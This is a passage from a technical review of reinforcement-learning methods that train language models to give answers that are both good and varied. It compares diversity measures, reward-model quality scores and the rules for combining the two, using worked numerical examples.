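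| Four different answers, all similarities 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.47 |

Opposite embeddings are an extreme case, since even the answers to unrelated queries in *Artificial Hivemind* had similarities slightly above zero. DGRPO's cap also removes this reversal by lowering the opposite pairs' score to 0.67. But the last two rows of the table use more ordinary similarities, where the cap has no effect, and averaging again gives a higher score to a group that repeats two ideas than to one with four different ideas.

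The determinant can also misjudge how different answers are. Two identical arrows and two pointing the opposite way score 1.61, the same as four copies of one answer, because an arrow pointing backwards adds no new dimension. With the identity matrix included, the determinant can also favour clusters. Four arrows spread evenly across a right angle in a plane score 2.11, while two copies of each outermost arrow score 2.20.

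Chen and colleagues tested the clustering argument by training a model to recommend a city to visit, with a short reason. They sampled 100 recommendations after each kind of training. With GRPO on quality alone, 97 were Tokyo and three were New York. With mean distance as the diversity score, 48 were New Orleans, 37 were Asheville, and the other 15 were split between Budapest and Barcelona. With the determinant, the model named 11 cities, most often Budapest (45), Chiang Mai (22) and New Orleans (19).

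The determinant did best, but its lead is smaller than the city counts suggest, because seven of its 11 cities came up only once. A traveller who asked twice would get the same city 94% of the time from the quality-only model, 38% of the time with mean distance and 29% with the determinant. Most of the gain came from having a diversity reward at all. The test also covers only one prompt. The embeddings reflect the reasons as well as the cities, so New Orleans and Asheville may be far apart because of what the model wrote about them.

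DQO's results depend heavily on how much of the identity matrix it adds. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, cutting the amount to a tenth raised the share of distinct 4-grams from 0.69 to 0.96 but lowered the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44. (Another table in the paper gives 5.92 for the original setting, and the fall would still be steep from there.) Much of this is because the smaller amount makes diversity count about five times as much relative to quality, even though the diversity weight stays the same. In a group of four, the gap in diversity score between identical answers and answers at right angles is 1.16 with the full identity matrix and 5.88 with a tenth of it. Halving the identity matrix raised the share of distinct 4-grams to 0.83 and left quality slightly higher, at 6.72.

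A single score for the whole group doesn't show how much each answer contributed. DQO handles this by comparing the group's score with and without each answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* criticises DQO for giving every answer in a group the same reward, which is true of DQO's basic objective but not of the version Chen and colleagues train with.

The extra computation is small. A training step took 41.5 seconds instead of 41.0 on general instructions and 22.5 instead of 21.0 on creative writing. The choice of embedding model made little difference, as the share of distinct 4-grams on Dolly stayed between 0.68 and 0.72 across three models. However, counting phrases can't show whether the three models led to equally varied ideas.

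### Distance from the centre of the group

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, use embeddings in yet another way. Their method, PPR-GDE, trains models for role-play, where a character should be able to respond to the same line in several ways. It splits the sampled answers into subgroups, averages the embeddings in each subgroup to find its centre, and measures how far each answer lies from that centre. It then rescales the distances:

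$$R_i = \frac{d_i - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

The answer farthest from the centre gets 1 and the closest gets 0. But if the gap between the largest and smallest distances is below a threshold, every answer in the subgroup gets 0.

The threshold checks whether some answers are farther from the centre than others, though Cao and colleagues describe it as a check that the answers are spread out enough to deserve a diversity reward. Four embeddings at right angles all lie 0.87 from their centre, so the gap is zero and all four answers get 0, just as four copies would. This does no harm within the group, because equal rewards don't favour any answer. The rescaling is more worrying because, just above the threshold, it stretches a slight difference in distance into the full range from 0 to 1. An answer that is only a little odd can therefore receive as much credit as one with a completely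 different idea.

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of the diversity reward by training a small Qwen model with and without it, then using a clustering algorithm to count the groups of similar responses to each prompt. The average was 2.27 clusters with the reward and 1.84 without it, while the share of distinct two-word phrases was about 0.61 in both cases. On an even smaller Qwen model, PPR-GDE produced more clusters than GRPO (3.02 against 2.39) but a smaller share of distinct two-word phrases (0.55 against 0.63), so it would look less varied than GRPO by phrase count alone.

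### Categories named by a judge

None of the embedding measures specifies what kind of difference it rewards. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos do specify this in their story-writing method, DivLM, which samples ten stories for each prompt and has a language model label their genre, style, tone and named entities. DivLM uses these labels to give each story four scores between 0 and 1, then averages them.

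For genre, style and tone, the aim is an even mix. Spreading ten stories over three tones means three or four stories per tone. If $\xi$ stories in the group share a given story's tone, counting itself, and $c_L$ and $c_H$ are the even share rounded down and up, the story's score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\min(|\xi - c_L|,\ |\xi - c_H|)}{10 - c_H}$$

When eight stories are sombre and two are humorous, each sombre story scores 0.33 and each humorous one 0.83. A lone humorous story among nine sombre ones scores 0.67, whereas in DARLING its rarity would be enough for full marks. DivLM also lowers scores when too many categories have the rounded-up count. Ten stories split evenly across five genres score 0.56 each because four of the nine available genres are missing.

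Names don't come from a fixed list, so DivLM scores them by overlap. For each name in a story, it computes the fraction of the other nine stories that use it. It then averages these fractions, subtracts the average from 1 and raises the result to the fifth power, which sharply lowers the score when names are heavily repeated. For example, if a story has two names, one unique and one used in all nine other stories, it scores 0.03. If only one other story uses the shared name, the score is 0.75. A cap keeps stories from gaining by including more names.

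The labels are fairly reliable, since the judge agrees with people almost as often as people agree with each other, but that agreement doesn't show that these are the right things to label. The labels also give results that a writer can interpret. On average, ten stories from the original Llama model covered fewer than two of the nine genres, while ten from the trained model covered between three and four.

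Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also replaced the category scores with average cosine distance and trained the model again. Both versions started from a Llama model with extra training on fiction. With cosine distance as the reward, the genre score rose from 0.41 to 0.55, but the tone score fell from 0.53 to 0.36 and the style score from 0.55 to 0.24. The stories had moved further apart in embedding space while becoming more uniform in tone and style. The comparison includes no run with the quality reward alone, so cosine distance may have failed to prevent this uniformity rather than caused it. The model trained on category scores reached an average cosine distance of 0.226, almost as high as the 0.230 reached by the model trained directly on cosine distance.

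### Deviation from a reference set

Every measure so far compares answers with others from the same group, so a group can score high without containing anything new. Suppose an untrained model, asked often enough about wallets, names Amazon, Fossil, Bellroy and Coach. A trained model that names each of these shops twice in eight answers gets a high diversity score, 6/7 for every answer, even though the untrained model would have suggested the same shops. If the trained model named the same obscure saddler eight times, its diversity score would be 0, although the suggestion would be new.

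Albalak and colleagues measure newness as deviation, which is an answer's average cosine distance from a fixed set of reference answers to the same prompt:

$$\text{Dev}(y) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} d(y, r)$$

Here $R$ is the reference set and $d$ is the same capped distance as in DGRPO. Their method, creative priming, uses deviation to train a separate model that writes a short text to guide the answering model. It also rewards spread among the answers, so eight recommendations of the same saddler would still score poorly. They evaluate a finished system by discarding answers with too little deviation or quality, then measuring the spread of the rest.

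The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Albalak and colleagues chose to measure the first kind because they could compare answers with a record of a model's earlier answers, but not with a record of all human thought. Deviation can therefore be high for an ordinary suggestion that the reference model does not produce. It can also be high for something the reference model occasionally produces, if the sample was too small to include it.

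Averaging is a weakness here as well, because an answer that copies one reference can score almost as high as a new one. Suppose the reference set contains eight answers whose vectors are at right angles to one another. An exact copy of one has distance 0 from that answer and 1 from the other seven, so its deviation is 0.875. A completely new answer would score 1. Distance to the nearest reference answer would separate the two cases much better, because the copy would score 0.

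The reference set also stays fixed while the model changes. If the model starts recommending the saddler often, the deviation score is as high on the thousandth recommendation as on the first. A score based on the current group falls as soon as the saddler becomes common, so there is good reason to use both scores.

### Short answers, long stories and ideas

None of these studies compares the measures across different kinds of writing, so any advice has to rest on how the measures work and on the partial tests above. For short answers such as a shop or a city, the measure should mainly detect whether two answers make the same choice. A learned classifier does this well, and counting how many answers share a choice keeps penalizing the most common one. 4-grams are the worst option because they depend on the wording around the choice and fail altogether on single words. Embeddings are a reasonable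 substitute when there are no labelled pairs for training a classifier. They are preferably used with the determinant or the nearest neighbour, because training on the average distance can produce a few distant clusters.

Long stories can differ in many ways at once, and naming categories with a judge lets the trainer decide which differences count. The experiment with cosine distance suggests that tone and style need their own rewards. To reward different plots, the trainer would have to add a category for plot and check that people can agree on its labels, which is likely to be harder than agreeing on whether a story is funny.

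For ideas, such as research hypotheses, spread within the group isn't enough, because a researcher gains little from ten varied suggestions that are all familiar. Deviation is the only one of these measures that addresses familiarity, and it needs a group measure alongside it. Comparing hypotheses with a model's earlier output tests whether they are new for that model, while comparing them with published work would come closer to testing whether they are new to the field. With either reference set, embeddings could miss a reversal of the claim. "Exercise improves sleep" and "exercise worsens sleep" contradict each other, but their embeddings may lie close together because they share a subject and most of their words.

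## Where the quality score comes from when nothing can be checked

If seven answers to the wallet question recommend Amazon and the eighth is a recipe for soup, the recipe scores highest on most measures of difference. The joint reward relies on the quality score to mark it down. That score usually comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between answers.

### Turning choices into numbers

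To produce the training data, people read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects these numbers to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

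$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is called the sigmoid. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

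This formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about wallets would leave each predicted choice unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary and can differ between prompts. An excellent answer can have a score of −3, and a positive score doesn't mean that an answer is good. Ordinary GRPO is unaffected because it subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant added to every score. But the constant no longer cancels when a trainer multiplies the score by a diversity score.

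The model also puts all answers to a prompt on one scale, which hides disagreement between readers. If 60% of readers prefer one story and 40% prefer another, the scores differ by about 0.41, whether the minority mildly likes its favourite or loves it. With the KL coefficient $\beta$ at 0.1, training to the optimum under that reward multiplies the odds of the first story over the second by about 58. If the reference model wrote the two equally often, the optimal model would write the majority's favourite rather than the other 98% of the time.

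DARLING takes its quality scores from Athene-RM-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reward model from Nexusflow. Albalak and colleagues use Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, including in their reruns of DARLING, and *Forty Shades of Blue* uses a variant of the same model for MoDA.

### Putting limits on the score

A Bradley-Terry score has no upper or lower limit. DARLING uses it as it is, but in creative priming and DGRPO, Albalak and colleagues first pass the raw score through a sigmoid:

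$$Q = \sigma\left(\frac{r - T}{\tau}\right)$$

The threshold $T$ is −5 and the temperature $\tau$, which sets how gradual the transition is, is 1. A raw score of −7 becomes 0.12, −5 becomes 0.5 and −3 becomes 0.88. The curve is almost flat at higher scores, so 0 becomes 0.993 and 10 becomes almost exactly 1, even though the Bradley-Terry model predicts that readers would nearly always choose the answer that scored 10. The sigmoid works as a soft pass mark. Once an answer is acceptable, raising its raw score further adds little reward, which also means there is little incentive to turn an acceptable story into an excellent one.

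A threshold of −5 only makes sense for a particular reward model, and applying it to every prompt assumes that the zero point stays roughly constant. MoDA avoids this assumption by setting a threshold for each prompt. Before training starts, the untrained model writes five answers, and the reward model scores them. From the lowest, mean and highest of these scores, MoDA calculates a threshold $t$ and a scale $w$:

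$$t = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s}), \qquad w = \gamma\,(\bar{s} - s_{\min} + \epsilon)$$

The quality reward for a new answer with score $s$ is then

$$r_{\text{qual}} = \mu \tanh\left(\frac{s - t}{w}\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid, but it runs from −1 to 1. The constant $\mu$ sets the size of the reward, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ adjust the threshold and the scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

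Suppose the five answers score −2, 0, 1, 2 and 4, and take $\alpha$ as 0.5 and $\gamma$ and $\mu$ as 1 for illustration. The threshold is −0.5 and the scale is 3. A new answer that scores 1 earns 0.46, one that scores 4 earns 0.91, and one that scores −2 earns −0.46. If the reward model added 5 to every score for this prompt, the threshold would also rise by 5 and the rewards would stay the same, which solves the zero-point problem.

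However, with only five answers, the lowest score has a large influence on the threshold. If the worst answer had scored −12 instead of −2, the threshold would have dropped to −9.5, and a new answer scoring −2 would have earned 0.59 instead of a negative reward.

The formula also works poorly on prompts where the untrained model already gives nearly the same answer every time. Five near-copies of one answer would have almost equal scores, say from 2.0 to 2.2 with a mean of 2.1. The threshold is then 2.05 and the scale about 0.1, so a different answer that scores 1.8 gets a reward of −0.99, nearly the lowest possible. Yet the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 43% of readers would choose that answer over the average near-copy. The answer would get no diversity credit either, because MoDA uses the same threshold as its quality gate. The quality score can therefore penalize new answers most on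 the prompts that most need them.

### Comparing answers directly

Cao and colleagues argue that converting comparisons into separate scores loses information. PPR-GDE therefore has a language-model judge compare answers during training instead of using a reward model. It splits the group into random pairs and shows each pair to the judge twice, in opposite orders, because judges can favour an answer for its position. An answer wins if the judge prefers it both times. If the verdict changes with the order, PPR-GDE drops both answers from the update.

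A losing answer gets a fixed negative reward, while a winning answer gets a positive reward multiplied by the length of the shortest winner in the group and divided by its own length. If the winners are 100, 200 and 400 words long, they receive the full reward, half and a quarter. This discourages padding in role-play dialogue, but in fiction it would penalize stories that need to be longer.

Arbitrary zero points can't arise here, but random pairing adds luck. The second-best answer in a group gets the same penalty as the worst if it is paired with the best. Dropping inconsistent pairs is a more serious problem for variety. A judge is most likely to be inconsistent when two answers are similar in quality. Such answers should be ranked by the diversity reward, but PPR-GDE removes both before that reward can affect the result.

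*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares every answer with all the others in its group. A frozen copy of the model from before training judges the answers on one criterion at a time, and an answer's score on that criterion is the share of its comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest carries half the weight, and the older ones share the rest.

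Having a model judge its own stories sounds circular, so Motwani and colleagues first tested whether it could recognize better writing than it usually produces. They had Qwen3 models write several stories for a prompt and choose the best by pairwise comparison. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from.

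If the judge picks one winner from every pair of stories in a group, the group's average win rate is always 0.5, however good or bad the stories are. A joint reward that uses win rates as its quality gate would therefore pass some stories from even the worst group.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric lists what a good answer should do, and a language-model judge scores the answer on each item. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) built a rubric for rewriting search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, and a judge scores each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each one. Before training on the rubric, they checked that its scores ranked good and bad rewrites as the experts had. Someone training a model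 to write fiction could do the same by asking editors to grade stories.

Finer scores also help GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. When Bansal and colleagues combined the rubric with automatic measures of search success, rewards varied within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% when the reward was only 0 or 1. The automatic measures account for part of that difference.

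Albalak and colleagues evaluate finished answers to creative prompts using six general criteria, including coherence and surprise, plus one to three criteria that a Claude model wrote for each prompt. For a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the extra criteria are emotional resonance and narrative economy.

Albalak and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring primers, the short texts that guide the answering model. One rubric averages scores for merits such as specificity. The other starts at 100 and subtracts points for faults, such as advice so generic that it would fit any prompt. Without a deviation reward, 64 samples contained an average of 16.1 distinct answers with the merit rubric and 10.4 with the fault rubric, counting only answers that were good enough and different enough from the original model's. Albalak and colleagues suggest that only subtracting points for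 faults leads the primer model to write cautious primers. Adding a deviation reward raised the averages to 22.8 and 21.5, almost closing the gap.

DivLM uses the simplest quality score. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos check whether a story follows the prompt, is complete and is free of meta-commentary, such as an introduction announcing the story. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the quality score is their average, except that stories with critical flaws in length or coherence get −1. A dull story and a brilliant one can both score 1, so a model can't learn to write well from these checks. But an original story that passes them all scores as high as a conventional one, and when every story in a group passes, only the diversity score determines which ones training encourages.

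### How well the scores match readers' preferences

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested automated judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit, using readers' votes to decide which story was preferred. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers 73% of the time. Reward models trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78%. Both results are far better than guessing, but the judges were still wrong on roughly one pair in four or five. Some of those errors may come from the votes, since a story's popularity also depends on how many people happened to see it.

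Results were much worse in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying and colleagues, 2025), a test with 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The two texts in each pair were similar in length and factual accuracy, so the choice between them was mainly a matter of taste. Standard reward models, the kind that DARLING, DGRPO and MoDA use, chose the human favourite 52.7% of the time on average, and language-model judges 53.9%, both barely better than chance. Reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding reached 81.8%, so the poor results may be due more to how most reward models work than to any limit on predicting taste.

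Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each example in part of *Artificial Hivemind*. Reward models and judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about an answer or when the answers were of similar quality. Joint rewards depend heavily on such cases because they are meant to preserve several good answers where readers have different favourites.

Judges may be more reliable for comparing whole models than single answers. After Motwani and colleagues trained a model, GPT-5.2 preferred its stories to the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons on a fiction benchmark, and human evaluators preferred the trained model 70.5% of the time. These similar rates don't show that GPT-5.2 and people liked the same stories. Two evaluators with these rates would agree on about 60% of pairs even if their individual choices were unrelated. Reinforcement learning depends on the individual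 choices because each answer gets its own reward.

### Length and formatting

*Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that its Skywork reward model tends to favour long answers, even when the prompt calls for a short one. After MoDA training, a GLM-4-9B model began answers with needless preambles like "As a model...". Removing them raised its quality score on NoveltyBench by 20%, from 2.74 to 3.30. MoDA penalizes answers beyond a certain length, but a single limit for all prompts can't stop a model from padding an answer that should be one word long.

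The runs by Albalak and colleagues suggest that limits on the score matter here too. Their DARLING model, which learned from raw Skywork scores, wrote long answers full of headings and lists. Asked to describe the first thing a time traveller notices, it produced a numbered analysis with cost estimates. DGRPO, which used the same reward model with a sigmoid, answered in one line. With an unlimited score, adding more of any feature that the reward model scores highly keeps raising the reward, while with a sigmoid the gains soon level off. However, the two runs also used different diversity scores, and DARLING trained for ten passes through the data instead of two, so the sigmoid may not be the main cause.

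### The preference for familiar text

Length and formatting are visible, and a trainer can penalize them. A preference for familiar wording and ideas is harder to detect. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and attributes it to human raters. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before and text they can process easily. The paper represents the bias by splitting the reward into true quality and a bonus for probable text:

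$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a base model, trained on ordinary text but not on human preferences. The coefficient $\alpha$, unrelated to the one in MoDA's threshold, is zero if raters don't care how typical an answer is.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, matching answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. Then they measured each answer's per-token probability under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the helpfulness ratings. This gave an $\alpha$ of 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM. If one answer's tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as another's, the odds that people rate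 it as more helpful increase by a factor of about 1.8 with the Llama estimate or 1.9 with the GLM estimate.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear prose is often more predictable than muddled prose, so part of the effect may be a reasonable preference for clarity. HelpSteer also contains general requests to an assistant, and readers may want more surprise from a poem than from technical instructions. The estimate is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence of how much of that preference is a mistake, especially in fiction.

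Even a modest bias can have a large effect after training. Putting the biased reward into the formula for the best attainable model gives

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \exp(r_{\text{true}}/\beta)$$

if the base model is also the reference model. With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 1, an answer that was ten times as probable as an equally good rival becomes about 37 times as probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ratio rises to about five million to one. These figures apply to answers of a single token, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average probability per token. They also describe where training would end up if it ran to completion, which real training doesn't.

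### If the quality score disfavours originality

A reward model trained on biased choices will probably learn the bias, and a diversity score only partly corrects it. Suppose a leather shop is as good a suggestion as Amazon but has a lower quality score because it is less familiar. When six of eight answers say Amazon, the diversity score strongly favors the shop. That advantage shrinks as the shop becomes more common, and disappears once the two are equally frequent. The bias in the quality score remains, so Amazon would still end up as the more common answer.

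A sigmoid can make the bias negligible among answers that score well above its threshold. With the settings of Albalak and colleagues, raw scores of 1 and 0 become 0.998 and 0.993. Near the threshold, the same one-point difference has a much larger effect, and scores of −4.5 and −5.5 become 0.62 and 0.38. The bias would therefore most hurt unusual answers that already score near the threshold.

Subtracting the estimated bias from every score effectively rewards improbable text, so this correction has the same weakness as a surprise score. Checks like DivLM's are safer where originality matters more than polish, because they set a minimum standard without ranking the stories that meet it. Trainers who want a finer score could test it on pairs of familiar and unusual answers that readers consider equally good. If the familiar answer usually scores higher, the gap is a direct estimate of the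 bias.

The same bias complicates evaluation. When Albalak and colleagues trained their primer for deviation as well as quality and diversity, a language-model judge's average score for the answers fell from 90.5 to 85.7 out of 100. The answers may have become worse as they became more unusual, or the judge may have scored them lower just for being unusual, although its rubric lists surprise as a merit. Asking readers to compare the answers would help distinguish these explanations.

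## Multiplying, adding or gating the two scores

GRPO needs a single reward for each answer, so every method must combine the quality and diversity scores into one number. The formula determines how much worse an unusual answer can be than the others and still get a higher reward. Below, $q_i$ is the quality score of answer $i$, $D_i$ is its diversity score and $R_i$ is the joint reward.

DARLING multiplies the two scores:

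$$R_i = q_i \times D_i$$

DGRPO also multiplies them, but first uses a sigmoid to put the quality score between 0 and 1.

PPR-GDE adds the scores, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much diversity counts:

$$R_i = q_i + \lambda D_i$$

DQO also adds a weighted diversity term, based on its determinant. Li and colleagues point out that trainers often add secondary rewards this way, for example to control length or format.

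DivLM and MoDA use a sum with a quality gate, which gives diversity credit only to answers whose quality reaches a threshold $t$:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} q_i + \lambda D_i & \text{if } q_i \ge t \\ q_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

DivLM sets $\lambda$ to 1 and uses the same threshold for every prompt. MoDA sets $\lambda$ to 100 and calculates a threshold for each prompt from the untrained model's answers. Its gate compares the reward model's raw score for the new answer with this threshold, but the quality term in the sum uses the score after the tanh formula. MoDA also subtracts penalties for excessive length, switching language and formatting faults.

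### One group under each rule

Suppose a model gives four answers to the wallet question. Two recommend Amazon, one with a helpful reason (quality 0.9) and one without (0.8). Another names a leather shop (0.7), and the last is a recipe for soup (0.2). Each Amazon answer differs from two of the other three, so its diversity score is 2/3. The leather shop and soup answers each differ from all three others, so their diversity scores are 1.

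| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Product | Sum, weight 1 | Sum, weight 3 | Sum, weight 3, gate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, with a reason | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Amazon, no reason | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Leather shop | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Soup recipe | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 3.20 | 0.20 |

On quality alone, both Amazon answers beat the leather shop. Multiplying by diversity puts the leather shop first and leaves the soup last. Ranking by the product depends on the ratio between quality scores, so an answer with a diversity score of 1 beats one with 2/3 if its quality is more than two-thirds of the other's. This is true of the leather shop but not of the soup.

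In a sum, the difference between quality scores matters instead. The leather shop is 0.2 below the better Amazon answer in quality and 1/3 above it in diversity, so it ranks first at any weight above 0.6. The soup scores higher than the plainer Amazon answer at weights above 1.8, and higher than the better one above 2.1. A trainer who wants the leather shop first and the soup last therefore needs a weight between 0.6 and 1.8. That range depends on the gaps in quality, which differ from prompt to prompt.

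With a gate at 0.5, the soup's reward is 0.2 at any weight, but the soup still affects the other answers' rewards. Half of each Amazon answer's diversity score comes from being different from the soup. Without the soup, the Amazon answers' diversity scores would be 1/2 and the leather shop's would still be 1, so the leather shop's lead would grow from 1/3 to 1/2. DivLM also counts failing answers when it calculates how common a genre or tone is.

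MoDA also compares each answer with every other answer in the group, including those that fail the gate. Because it uses only the nearest neighbour, an irrelevant answer, such as a recipe, can't raise another answer's score. But a garbled copy of a good answer can become that answer's nearest neighbour and remove most of its diversity credit. Measuring diversity only among the answers that pass the gate would prevent this.

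### When quality scores fall below zero

Subtracting 1 from every quality score in the group changes the ranking by product. The scores become −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.8, and the products become −0.07, −0.13, −0.30 and −0.80. The Amazon answer with a reason returns to first place, and the leather shop falls behind both Amazon answers. Multiplying a negative number by a smaller fraction brings it closer to zero, so repetition now raises an answer's reward. If all four answers had recommended Amazon, each would have earned 0, the best possible reward when every quality score is negative.

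This matters because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model is arbitrary. Moving it has no effect on how a sum ranks the answers, but in a product, any constant $c$ in the quality score acts as an extra diversity reward:

$$(q_i + c) \times D_i = q_i D_i + c D_i$$

A large positive constant is also harmful. If the reward model added 2 to every score, the products would be 1.93, 1.87, 2.70 and 2.20, and the soup would score higher than both Amazon answers. It scores higher than the better Amazon answer at any constant above 1.2.

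Li and colleagues chose to multiply the two scores partly to avoid matching their scales and tuning a weight. But the reward model's zero point still acts as a weight, one that nobody chose and that can vary between prompts. Their formula puts only the diversity score between 0 and 1, and the paper describes no shift or limit for the quality score. Negative scores may therefore have affected DARLING's training, depending on what scores the Athene reward model produced and whether the released code adjusts them.

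Most of the scores were probably positive, or the code made them so. If most had been negative, the product would have pushed the model towards repetition, but the trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a slightly higher Distinct score than the untrained model.

The same may not hold for other reward models. Albalak and colleagues centred their sigmoid on a Skywork score of −5, which suggests that acceptable answers can score below zero. They trained DARLING on raw Skywork scores, so multiplying by diversity would have penalized any such answer for being different from the rest. That could have put DARLING at a disadvantage in their comparison, though they don't report how often it happened.

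A sigmoid removes the problem because its output is always positive. It also makes the product behave like a soft gate. When the quality score is well below the sigmoid's threshold, even a unique answer gets little reward, and when it is well above, the reward depends almost entirely on diversity. On math problems, the verifier gives 1 or 0, so DARLING's product is already an exact gate. A correct solution gets its diversity score as the reward, and a wrong one gets zero, however unusual it is.

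### Where each rule leads after long training

A single group shows only which answers earn more at one moment. As training makes an answer more common, its diversity score falls until its advantage disappears. An idealised calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows where that process ends. It assumes that the model can move probability freely between clusters, that the classifier makes no mistakes and that there is no KL penalty. The last assumption is fairly close to DARLING's training on open-ended prompts, where the KL coefficient was only 0.001.

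Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that belong to a cluster of quality $q$. On average, a share $1-p$ of the other answers in a group lies outside the cluster, whatever the size of the group. Under the product, an answer from the cluster therefore earns on average

$$q\,(1-p)$$

Training makes a cluster more common if it earns more than the average. This raises $p$ and lowers what each answer in the cluster earns. The process stops when all surviving clusters earn the same amount, $k$, which means that each has a share of $p = 1 - k/q$. The shares of the $m$ surviving clusters must add up to 1, so

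$$k = \frac{m-1}{\sum 1/q}$$

A cluster disappears if its quality is below $k$, because even a unique answer can't earn more than its quality score.

Suppose the model can recommend only Amazon (quality 1.0), a leather shop (0.8) or a shoe shop with a small shelf of wallets (0.4). If it keeps recommending only Amazon and the leather shop, $k$ is 1/(1 + 1.25), or 0.44. The shoe shop's quality is below 0.44, so the model stops recommending it. Amazon ends with 56% of the answers and the leather shop with 44%.

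Under a sum, a cluster earns $q + \lambda(1-p)$. If $m$ clusters survive and their average quality is $\bar{q}$, setting their earnings equal gives

$$p = \frac{1}{m} + \frac{q - \bar{q}}{\lambda}$$

The difference between two surviving clusters' shares equals the difference in their quality divided by the weight. Doubling the weight halves the difference in shares, provided both clusters survive.

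| Rule | Amazon (1.0) | Leather shop (0.8) | Shoe shop (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Product | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Product, with 1 added to each quality score | 43% | 37% | 19% |
| Sum, weight 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Sum, weight 2 | 47% | 37% | 17% |
| Sum, weight 2, gate at 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 0% |

Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding. Adding 1 to the quality scores in a product has nearly the same effect as using a sum with a weight of 2. Either change brings back the shoe shop. With the gate, a higher weight only evens out the shares of Amazon and the leather shop, and at MoDA's weight of 100 they would be almost equal.

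Multiplying leads to a much worse outcome when the quality scores are negative. If the reward model subtracted 1.5 from each score, the three shops would score −0.5, −0.7 and −1.1. A model that always recommended the shoe shop would earn 0, because its answers would have no diversity. Its first Amazon answer would earn about −0.5, so training would discourage that answer, and the model could get stuck on the worst of the three shops. A model that started from an even mix would move towards Amazon, but it would still end up giving only one answer.

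Real training will not reach these exact shares, because the calculation assumes that every cluster keeps appearing in the samples. Training can't reward a shop that the model never names in its groups of eight answers. The product also gives no signal about quality when every answer in a group falls in the same cluster. If all eight answers recommend Amazon, every diversity score is 0, so a clear answer and a rambling one both get a joint reward of 0, whereas a sum would still give the clear one a higher reward.

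### Questions with one right answer

The same equations give the quality an additional answer needs to survive alongside the others. If $m$ clusters are equally good, $k$ is $(m-1)/m$ of their quality. With two good answers, a third must be more than half as good, and with ten, another must be more than 90% as good. The product therefore requires higher quality when there are already many good answers, which is what a trainer would want. But with only one good answer, $k$ is zero, and any other answer with a positive score survives.

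Suppose a model gives eight answers when asked for the capital of France. Seven are Paris, with a quality score of 0.9, and one is Lyon, with a quality score of 0.2. Each Paris answer has a diversity score of 1/7, so its product is 0.13. The Lyon answer has a diversity score of 1, so its product is 0.20, and training on this higher reward makes Lyon more common. In the idealised calculation, Lyon ends up as 18% of the model's answers.

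A sum with a weight of 1 has almost the same fault and produces Lyon 15% of the time, but lowering the weight to 0.7 or less removes Lyon. A gate between 0.2 and 0.9 removes it at any weight. An ungated product removes the wrong answer only if that answer's quality score is zero or below, though a score close enough to zero makes it very rare.

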